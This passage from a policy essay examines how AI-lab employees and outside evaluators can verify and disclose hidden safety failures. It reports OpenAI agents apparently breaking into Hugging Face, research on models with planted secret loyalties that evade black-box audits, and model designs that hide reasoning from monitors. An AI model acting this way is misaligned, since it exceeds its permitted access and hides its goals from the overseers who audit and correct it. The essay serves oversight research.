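Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether anyone shared a real secret. But the American whistleblower laws compared earlier protect reports to officials and managers, not to nonprofit evaluators, so an employee is much safer if her company has agreed in advance what she may tell an evaluator.

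### Inspection and supervised access

The attorney general could ask experts to confirm the score on the company's premises. METR and Redwood Research did something similar at OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they noticed gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

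The investigators also had more material than people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Inspectors cannot show that a company has given them everything, and they may not ask for the San Francisco test if they have never heard of it. An employee's summary can therefore make an inspection far more effective.

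METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access to a model into three levels:

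- **Black-box access** lets an evaluator send queries and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word.
- **White-box access** lets her examine all the internal calculations and fine-tune the model.

Black-box access would probably be enough to repeat the San Francisco test, provided the company switched off its filters. If the model failed again, that would be strong evidence, but it might pass only because the evaluator asked the wrong questions. Deeper access and more time make such misses less likely. Charnock and colleagues note that two evaluators, Apollo Research and AISI, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

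The company can give an evaluator even white-box access through its own servers, so no copy of the weights has to leave. Charnock and colleagues propose adding temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site rooms for reading documents. They accept that some risk remains, since an evaluator may work out a model's size from its outputs or carry know-how to another client. Evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

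Two newer techniques would reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can process data without showing it to the machine's operator. The company could load its weights and the evaluator could load her secret test questions, and neither would see the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could show that a particular model produced a particular answer. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them for large models.

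### Fixing which model somebody tested

The company might give inspectors a safer version of the model than the one that failed. A cryptographic hash can expose the switch. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string, and with a good method nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

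If the company recorded the fingerprint when the researcher ran her test, an inspector could later recalculate it from the stored weights to check that the file was the same, without taking a copy. A match would not show how the model behaves or whether the company is using that file. To check whether the file is in use, the inspector would have to take the fingerprint from the weights running on the company's servers. Even if that matched, the surrounding instructions, tools and filters could have changed since the test.

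A mismatch doesn't prove deception either, because converting the weights to a smaller format also changes the fingerprint. If the company recorded no fingerprint at the time of the test, there is nothing to compare the current one with.

### Redaction, and small public models

A company can publish a report with its secrets removed and let an outsider check the removals. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the full report on Claude Opus 4.6 with the public version. It examined what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the removals were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report.

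Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as intellectual property, although one of those was only commercially sensitive. METR thought publishing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and do little to improve public understanding of the risk, though part of one could have been published with little downside.

The check covered only what Anthropic had written in the report. In private correspondence, METR learned that an automated scan of the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had done a basic review of those tasks by hand, which largely reassured METR. But the report did not mention the scan's failure, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included facts like this one. The company in San Francisco could likewise publish an unredacted report that never mentioned the failed test.

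Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that a laboratory that releases a frontier model should have to publish a small "analog" model for the public to test, between 0.5% and 5% of the size, within one to three months. The analog would use the same training data and learn from the larger model's outputs. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost less than $100,000.

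In some experiments, a correction developed on one small model also suppressed a planted fault in somewhat larger ones. These results support using smaller models as analogs in research, but an analog is poor evidence about a particular frontier model. A model a fiftieth of the size might fail all 20 tasks in a weapons test while the original succeeds at 14. The analog would also be ready too late for anyone to give a warning before release.

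### Whether evaluators can publish what they find

METR has said that it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings, and that nobody should call that work an audit.

By 2026 METR could do more. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers internal models at four leading laboratories, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. METR had used non-public material, and it could report these findings without anyone publishing Claude's weights.

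On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of an employee, and Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI. However, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

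Anthropic announced its terms ten days later. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and the METR employees can publicly dispute its redactions without revealing what it removed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Less trusted evaluators get narrower access and need approval to publish.

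Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory.

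OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said in a blog post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company could often approve team members and choose which staff they spoke to.

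Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and the San Francisco company in the invented case failed to keep its own. Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If an employee told Apollo about a hidden result, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Under Anthropic's terms, METR could publish the finding if it learned of the test.

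Evaluators who are legally free to publish can still face pressure over what they write. METR and Redwood stood by their Hugging Face findings, but said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. A law that guaranteed evaluators entry would reduce that pressure.

### A report full of capability information

Sometimes the information that reveals a risk is also a valuable secret. The fired OpenAI researchers said they had warned colleagues about new model designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand or control. People can monitor models such as o1 by reading the reasoning they write out. A design that hid this reasoning would be a safety problem, but describing the design could also help a competitor build it.

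Even METR's team embedded at Anthropic may not routinely see details of model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that the company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic therefore decides when the stakes are high enough.

An employee could still tell an official that the company plans to use a model whose reasoning nobody can read, without disclosing how the model works. The official could test the claim by asking the company to show the model's reasoning. If the company said that the design was safe for technical reasons, an expert would need to examine the design, preferably under a court's confidentiality order. A redacted report can therefore start an inquiry, but the official might need more information to reach a conclusion.

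### Hidden loyalties and backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger switches on. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, and may do so in circumstances that are hard to guess. Hidden behaviour like this is the best argument for examining weights, because the model can behave normally in almost every test.

Suppose the loyalty appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. An evaluator who samples 1,000 conversations at random has a 1 − 0.9999^1,000 chance of seeing it, or about 10%. (The rate is invented.)

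In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open-weight models to be loyal to one politician and tried to detect the loyalty by querying them. The audits failed when the auditors did not know which politician the models favoured. When they did know, standard techniques still succeeded in fewer than one in five attempts. Auditors who also knew the circumstances that activated the loyalty saw it more often, but unmodified models sometimes gave loyal-looking answers too, so an auditor who knew what to look for could accuse an innocent company.

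Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model picked out planted examples even when they were a small part of the data, though less precisely as they became rarer. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that study a model's internals, but they cite earlier work in which such methods recovered hidden objectives that direct questioning had missed. Neither approach is certain to work on a frontier model whose developer is hiding something.

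These results support giving evaluators white-box access to the model and letting them search its training data, both of which are possible inside the laboratory. Publishing the weights would let more people study the model's internals but would not give them the training data. If an employee suspects that a model has a secret loyalty, a record of who ordered the training may therefore be better evidence than the finished model.

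The current assessments might still miss a model's loyalty to a company's leaders if those leaders had ordered it. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, but a model with this loyalty would be doing what the leaders intended.

### When the regulator is complicit

Even if the Office of Emergency Services had quietly agreed that the San Francisco company could omit its result, the researcher could still go to the state attorney general or to federal authorities, whose interests may differ from the Office's. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", while the federal government was relying largely on a voluntary accord with the laboratories.

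If every official she could approach was involved or unwilling to act, the case for going to a journalist would be much stronger. She would need evidence of the officials' conduct, such as a message agreeing to the omission, and the weights would contain no such evidence.

### The least that lets somebody check

These cases suggest that an employee should disclose only what a recipient needs to check her claim, and should start with someone who has the power to investigate. She has good reason to go to others only if that person has failed to act or plainly would not. If proof depends on the weights, independent examiners should study them where they are stored.

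The hardest case for this rule is a model that is secretly loyal to people who control both the laboratory and the government. They could choose friendly evaluators, delete the training records and ignore every complaint. A copy of the weights might then be the only evidence left. A court or legislature could in principle have experts examine the copy confidentially, but the employee would have little legal protection for taking it. The people under suspicion might also control the court or legislature.

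Publication would let independent researchers look for the loyalty. They might search for months without proving anything, while criminals and foreign governments used the model immediately. The rule still advises against publishing in that case, so a true warning might go unproved.

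## What past disclosures achieved

Employees who take evidence to officials or journalists risk their careers, so it matters how often such disclosures work. In American finance and health care, whistleblowers have helped the government recover billions of dollars and seem to have discouraged later fraud. The record at AI companies is shorter. It is also harder to interpret, because most sources are anonymous and it is often unclear whether a disclosure caused what followed.

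### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), Ethan Beri of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research institute, studied what moves people to report wrongdoing. The views in the paper are their own, not their institutions'. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

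Beri usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on a case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work. The dataset has 58 fields per case, covering the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, how the person reported it and the apparent motive. If the sources did not settle a question, Beri marked the answer unclear, so many of the results are ranges.

At least 26 of the 30 people acted partly for moral reasons. Ten also had a grudge, and eight had some prospect of money. Because whistleblowers like to give flattering accounts of themselves, Beri compared several people's versions of events and looked at what colleagues who stayed silent stood to gain or lose. In an earlier study, pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who could have earned large rewards, also mostly cited integrity, justice and altruism as their motives.

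Between 17 and 20 of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most commonly harassment. At least six lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 13 to 17 people and helped the careers of at least five. At least 12 had doubted beforehand that anyone would act on their report.

Half of them first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 25 ended up going outside it. These figures probably understate how often internal reporting works, because nobody becomes famous when a manager quietly fixes the problem. Fame also distorts the figures on anonymity. Only four people tried to stay anonymous, and the authorities later identified two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner.

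The sample's most important limit is that it includes only people who succeeded in drawing attention to the wrongdoing. Beri and Baker could not compare them with people who were ignored by officials or never spoke up, so their data cannot show how likely a disclosure is to succeed. Government bodies also account for 43% of the cases. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), American law generally protects public employees better than private-sector employees, and private companies build most large AI models.

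Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would handle tips about the AI industry:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty that results from their tip.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Forbid employers to retaliate, and ideally look for violations without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
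5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Secure the office's computers so that nobody can steal whistleblowers' names.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to assess its tips.
8. Publicise the programme through press releases and compulsory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements by officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider adding an advice service for people who are distressed or unsure whether they have seen a violation.

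The 30 cases are good evidence for the ban on retaliation but weak evidence for rewards, because only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. On rewards, Beri and Baker rely mainly on experiments, economic theory and the experience of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### What rewards buy

The SEC has run its reward programme since 2011. A person who volunteers original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The largest award so far was $279 million, according to the law firm Troutman (2025).

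National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) compares the last four fiscal years, which end on 30 September:

| Fiscal year | Tips received | Awards | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | About $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | About $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | About $158 million | 348 |

The number of tips is a poor measure of success. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips the SEC received in 2025, and the SEC paid only 48 people that year while refusing awards to 275. In 2026 it paid 65. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026), writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier but still strongly supports the programme. Awards depend on the SEC bringing cases and normally come years after the tip, so the fall in enforcement since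 2023 may reduce payments later in the decade.

The best evidence on how rewards affect whistleblowers comes from the False Claims Act, a law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines more than 5,000 of these lawsuits, filed between 1994 and 2012. During that period, three appeals courts issued rulings that raised the likely rewards in their regions, so the researchers could compare those regions with the rest of the country.

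Larger rewards brought 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated for 36.5% longer on average and joined a slightly larger share of the cases, and more of them ended in settlements. This suggests that the additional claims were not mostly worthless, since the department would be expected to dismiss worthless claims quickly. Dey and colleagues also found no sign that employees had stopped raising problems with their employers first.

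The researchers then tracked as many as 1,168 of the whistleblowers. Employees reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases, and companies fired them in more than a third. Up to ten years later, their annual income was still about $5,500 to $6,500 lower than that of similar colleagues. The researchers inferred income from each person's neighbourhood, so they could easily have missed pay losses that did not force a move. They estimated the expected reward at about $140,000, which would more than cover ten years of such losses.

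For a laboratory researcher who earns $400,000 a year, $140,000 is about four months' pay. A share of the penalty might not be much better, because California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A reward on the SEC's scale would be at most $300,000, and the researcher might also lose company stock worth far more. Rewards would therefore do little for well-paid staff unless legislators also raised the penalties. Rewards might matter more to contractors who label data or review chatbot conversations, some of whom have already become important sources.

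### Whether companies behave better afterwards

In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), Leder-Luis estimated how much successful lawsuits saved Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled. He studied four groups of lawsuits, each about one kind of improper billing. For each group, he compared spending on the care involved with spending on similar kinds of care that the lawsuits did not affect and whose costs had been rising in the same way. He treated the gap that opened after the lawsuits as the money saved.

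The companies paid $1.9 billion to settle, but Medicare saved an estimated $18.9 billion in the first five years after the suits began, so most of the benefit came from bills that companies never sent. Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful cases, so an ordinary lawsuit probably saves much less.

*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, by Berger and Lee, compares two groups of companies to assess the SEC's programme. Some companies were already exposed to state laws that rewarded whistleblowers, because those states' pension funds owned their shares. Others first became exposed to whistleblower rewards in 2011, through the SEC's programme. The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the rest. The study based these estimates on patterns in company accounts, not on proven frauds, and did not measure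 the programme's costs.

A third study may be more relevant to the main federal AI bill, which offers no rewards. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) found that financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell after employees made allegations, and stayed lower for at least two more years. Wilde compared 317 public companies whose staff had filed retaliation complaints between 2003 and 2010 with similar companies, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. The SEC had not yet started its reward programme, so employees' reports can apparently change a company's behaviour without one.

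Lawsuits do not always have this effect. Some American ambulance companies billed the government for taking dialysis patients to appointments when the patients did not need an ambulance. *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (Leder-Luis, 2026) reported that civil cases against such companies had no effect on the practice and that criminal cases reduced it by about 20%. When the government began to require proof of medical need before it paid, payments fell by 68% and stayed down. That rule is more like a compulsory safety test before a model's release than like whistleblowing.

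Disclosures make financial accounts more honest, an effect researchers can measure by counting improper bills and misstated profits. Researchers cannot yet tell whether disclosures also make AI laboratories safer, because nobody has a comparable count of concealed safety tests.

### Disclosures from AI companies

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that the company's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures. He reported the problem internally and then posted a letter online, which Microsoft's lawyers told him to remove. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board and made the letters public. Within days Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he described. His claim was unusually hard to ignore because anyone could check it by typing the same prompts.

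Press coverage in May 2024 made OpenAI give up its exit agreements. That July, a complaint to the SEC from anonymous employees became public. They alleged that OpenAI's contracts illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley took up their complaint, and in May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

Most later disclosures were also anonymous. In *Anonymous Sources*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) selected 30 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of which concerned AI safety. AIWI helps insiders find confidential advice and campaigns for stronger whistleblower laws. It lists what happened after each disclosure without showing that the disclosure was the cause. In the case of Meta's Llama 4, engineers told reporters that the largest version was not ready and that Meta had submitted a specially tuned version to a public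 benchmark. AIWI includes about 600 layoffs among the results, but a disappointing model could have led to those without any leak.

**Meta's rules for chatbots.** The disclosure with the clearest result came from an anonymous Meta employee in August 2025. Reuters reported on a 200-page internal document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it. The attorneys general of 44 states wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. Meta could not plausibly deny the policy because the source had provided the document itself, and a written rule was quick and easy to change.

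**xAI and child abuse material.** In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider that users had asked the company's chatbot, Grok, for child sexual abuse material and that Grok had sometimes produced it. One worker had resigned because there was so much of this material. American companies are supposed to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. xAI sent the center no AI-related reports in 2024, while other companies sent about 67,000.

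In February 2026 more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X told the *Washington Post* that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers the AI tools could be used to make such material, and that the safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Internal documents supported their account. French police raided the company's offices days later. AIWI says the story gave regulators important evidence, but the story is unlikely to have caused the raid, because French prosecutors had been investigating X since early 2025.

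These workers went to the press even though xAI's safety framework promised that staff could report violations anonymously without retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture", largely because of such promises, but noted that they gave little detail. Protection from retaliation was of limited use if managers ignored repeated warnings, as the former employees say they did.

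**Grok's public failures.** Grok also spread a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in May 2025 and made antisemitic remarks that July. Employees described disorder inside the company, and xAI's lawyers, in a letter to members of Congress, blamed outdated instructions for the July remarks. Turkey blocked Grok and a US agency cancelled a contract. Grok's posts were public, so the employees probably did more to explain the failures than to cause these consequences.

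**OpenAI's safety tests.** In April 2025 eight people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had sometimes tested earlier versions than the ones it released. One of the eight had tested OpenAI's o3 model. Testers of an earlier model had needed two months to discover some dangerous abilities. AIWI says that METR supported the account and that members of Congress began to ask questions, but does not say that OpenAI went back to longer tests.

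**OpenAI's economic research.** In December 2025, four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI could harm the economy. At least two researchers had left. One departing economist, Tom Cunningham, wrote that the team was torn between rigorous work and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". The story attracted wide coverage, but AIWI records no change in what OpenAI publishes.

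AIWI does not say what happened to most of the anonymous sources. Named employees have sometimes faced serious consequences, although their employers dispute the reasons. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026 and three safety researchers that October, but denied dismissing any of them for raising concerns.

Outsiders usually don't hear about disclosures that fail, such as a tip a journalist cannot confirm or a complaint an official ignores. Even a complete list of published stories would therefore exaggerate how often speaking up works.

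None of these employees released a model's weights. Officials and companies responded to statements, documents and behaviour that others could observe. The people who leaked LLaMA and Mistral's older model do not seem to have been warning anyone about a danger, so no past case shows whether leaking a frontier model would make a laboratory safer.

### How OpenAI looked for leakers

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff had built a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to AIWI's summary, the tool could read the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. Staff gave it a news article, and it searched for internal material that matched the text and identified who had access to that material. The report came from one anonymous source, and AIWI does not say whether the tool ever found a leaker.

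A search like this can produce a short list of suspects. Suppose, using invented figures, that an article contains facts from two documents, and 300 employees could open the first and 80 the second, but only 15 could open both. The company can question those 15 people instead of several thousand. It could still punish the wrong person, because it doesn't know which of them spoke, or whether one of them innocently mentioned the facts to a colleague who did.

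Companies have long compared leaked stories with access records to find the source. An AI system can do in minutes what might take investigators weeks, which makes it practical to check every unwelcome article, including one that reveals a failed safety test and no trade secrets. The same tool would also help a company find someone who is sending training methods to a rival, which is a legitimate reason to search.

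In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 after he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a new recruit. Lawmakers could adopt a similar rule for AI companies, letting them investigate the theft of secrets but forbidding them to search for a person who had made a protected report. The rule would not help most of AIWI's sources, because American law gives little protection to people who go to the press. As anonymity becomes less reliable, legal protection against dismissal becomes more important to anyone thinking of speaking out.

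### Incidents that came out by other routes

The public learned of the most serious known AI incident of July 2026 from the victim, not from employees. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

If nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack until 20 July, no employee could have reported it sooner. Someone might have prevented it by warning that the test environment was not properly sealed, but the law might not have protected a warning about a mere risk. After 20 July, an employee could have told the outside investigators which records to request before the investigators noticed the gaps in their transcripts.

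In another case that year, OpenAI learned of a breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government weeks later. The government could have started protecting patients earlier if an employee had alerted it as soon as the company knew. But SB 53 does not cover reports to foreign governments, so an employee in San Francisco who wrote directly to Australian officials would have had no clear protection under it. Telling a US federal agency would have been safer, but the employee would have had to rely on that agency to pass the warning on.

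Mandatory incident reporting requires the company itself to tell the government. California requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. In the European Union, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

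The great advantage of such a duty is that nobody has to risk their job to trigger it. Officials also receive comparable reports, so they may notice that several laboratories have had the same failure, whereas a whistleblower usually knows about only one company.

These laws would have done less in July than one might expect. A 15-day period starting on 20 July would have ended on 4 August, almost three weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. California may not have required a report, because it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Its definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue for months over whether the July attack fits. The Medicare case shows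 another gap, since a report to a California office does not by itself warn a foreign victim.

Legislators could fix much of this by covering serious intrusions whether or not anyone is hurt, shortening the deadline, and requiring the company to notify the victim at the same time. A company could still fail to notice an incident, classify it as minor, or leave out embarrassing details. Its employees are most likely to know when that happens. Under SB 53, a safety employee can tell the attorney general that her company has illegally withheld an incident report, and she does not have to prove that the incident was catastrophic.

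## How rules for sharing information should respond when laws change

An employee who reports a hidden safety test under SB 53 is relying on that law to protect her when a court hears her case, which may be years later. Samuel Shadrach, who would accept weights becoming public in order to end AI companies' secrecy, thinks such confidence is misplaced. On LessWrong in 2025, he argued that laws don't hold when they conflict with the incentives of powerful people. He expected AI to become the US government's top national security issue by 2026 or 2027. He predicted that officials would then classify much of what the laboratories know, and that they could do so even after somebody had leaked it.

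If he is right, people who receive disclosures can't base their plans on current law. His prediction has partly come true, but the historical cases he cites support a narrower claim.

### Classifying information after a leak

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the conditions for classifying information in the United States. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it, and an official must be able to describe how disclosure would damage national security. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, though they initially judge their own compliance.

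Under the order, a leak does not automatically end classification. Shadrach is also right that officials can classify a government document for the first time after somebody has leaked it. But when a laboratory tests its own model at its own expense, the government neither owns nor controls the result, so officials could not classify it, though they could classify the government's own score for the same model.

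A president could change these conditions without Congress, which leaves much of classification policy to the executive, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (2010) notes. But the ownership condition in President Clinton's 1995 order was still there in the White House's *Executive Order 12958* as President George W. Bush amended it. Congress could go further than any president has. Since 1946 it has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone works them out, even without government help, and it could pass a similar law for AI.

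Shadrach's first example is Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician who disclosed in 2006 that equipment in San Francisco was copying internet traffic for the National Security Agency (NSA). He gave company documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that was suing AT&T. *Declaration of Lee Tien Regarding Partial Filing of Documents* (Tien, 2006) states that a Justice Department lawyer warned EFF that the papers might contain classified information and asked for copies.

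The department then let EFF file the papers under seal. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Mark Klein*, Klein (2006) said the department had reviewed the papers and chosen not to classify them. EFF's *Klein Declaration and Other Internal Documents to Stay Sealed for Now* likewise says that only AT&T's trade secret claims kept the evidence sealed. Both accounts come from AT&T's opponents, but the judge unsealed Klein's declaration in October 2007 with the parties' agreement.

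A commenter on LessWrong offered Klein as a counterexample to Shadrach's pessimism. Klein had made an important disclosure under his own name and escaped punishment. The commenter attributed this partly to officials and judges feeling bound by the law. Shadrach said in the same exchange that Klein's material was not classified.

Klein stayed out of prison, but his case does support Shadrach's broader claim, because Congress changed the law in favour of AT&T, the company he exposed. The judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit against AT&T, and the company appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, Congress gave telephone companies retroactive immunity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hepting v. AT&T*, and this ended the suit.

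Shadrach's other examples are Hillary Clinton's emails, photographs of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and an Army report on Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. Government employees produced all of this material, so the examples offer little evidence about a private laboratory's files. The State Department classified many of Clinton's emails years after she sent or received them, but nobody prosecuted her. An appeals court ruled against the government in 2008 in the dispute over photographs of prisoner abuse, and Congress then passed a law that let the Defense Secretary withhold them.

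Two cases he does not list are closer to what he fears. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned air marshals of a hijacking threat, then sent them an unclassified text message cancelling overnight assignments to save money. A marshal, Robert MacLean, complained to his superiors and then to an inspector general's office. An agent there told him nothing could be done, according to The New York Times. MacLean then went to a reporter, and the government quickly reversed the cuts.

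The agency fired MacLean three years later, when it discovered that he was the source, Federal News Network reported. It formally labeled the message "sensitive security information" only after dismissing him. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in his favor in 2015. According to FIRE, a free speech group, the Court held that he kept his whistleblower protection because an agency regulation, not a statute, barred the disclosure. The law protected him, but it took almost 12 years. He would probably have lost if the message had been properly classified.

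Thomas Drake, an NSA official, faced Espionage Act charges in 2010 for keeping documents at home. One had been marked unclassified, but prosecutors argued that he should have known it was secret. In 2011, after he had lost his career, they dropped all ten felony charges in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. They did not get the conviction they wanted, but classifying the document retroactively helped them keep him in court for more than a year.

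### What the ban on retroactive criminal law covers

The US Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which punish an act that was legal when somebody did it or increase the punishment for a crime already committed. The European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar ban. If Congress made it a crime next year to disclose a laboratory's safety tests, prosecutors could not use the new law against an employee who had disclosed them this year.

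The ban on retroactive punishment applies only to past acts. A website that keeps an article online after the law changes, or an archive that sends out another copy, may be committing a new offence. Somebody who received a document lawfully could break a new law by refusing to return it.

The ban also doesn't prevent officials from finding new uses for old laws. The Espionage Act protects information "relating to the national defense", whether or not anyone has classified it. A prosecutor could argue that this phrase had always covered the results of a hacking test. Courts can reject an interpretation that nobody could have foreseen, but the employee would have to wait for a ruling. In June 2026 the Commerce Department broadened its reading of an existing export statute in this way, then withdrew its order before a court could rule.

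People have less protection against retroactive changes to civil law. The Supreme Court decided in 1798 that the ban on retroactive laws covers only criminal punishment, so Congress could pass a law cancelling an employee's right to sue over a past dismissal. Since 1994 courts have presumed that Congress does not intend a law to apply retroactively unless it says so clearly, as it did in the telephone companies' case.

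Shadrach also claims that officials could classify a whistleblower's evidence and so keep her from using it in court. This risk is greater if she sues than if she is prosecuted. In a criminal case, a 1980 law lets the judge substitute a summary for a secret document, but only if she can defend herself about as well with the summary. If the government still refuses to release something she needs, the judge can dismiss the charge. In a civil case, the government can claim that a state secret is at stake, and a judge who agrees may have to dismiss her suit.

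### AI rules and promises that changed

American rules on AI have changed quickly. The January 2025 export control on weights lasted about four months before officials stopped enforcing it, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. Both reversals favoured AI companies. This makes Shadrach's claim hard to test. Governments and companies have conflicting incentives, so he could explain almost any outcome by saying that one incentive was stronger.

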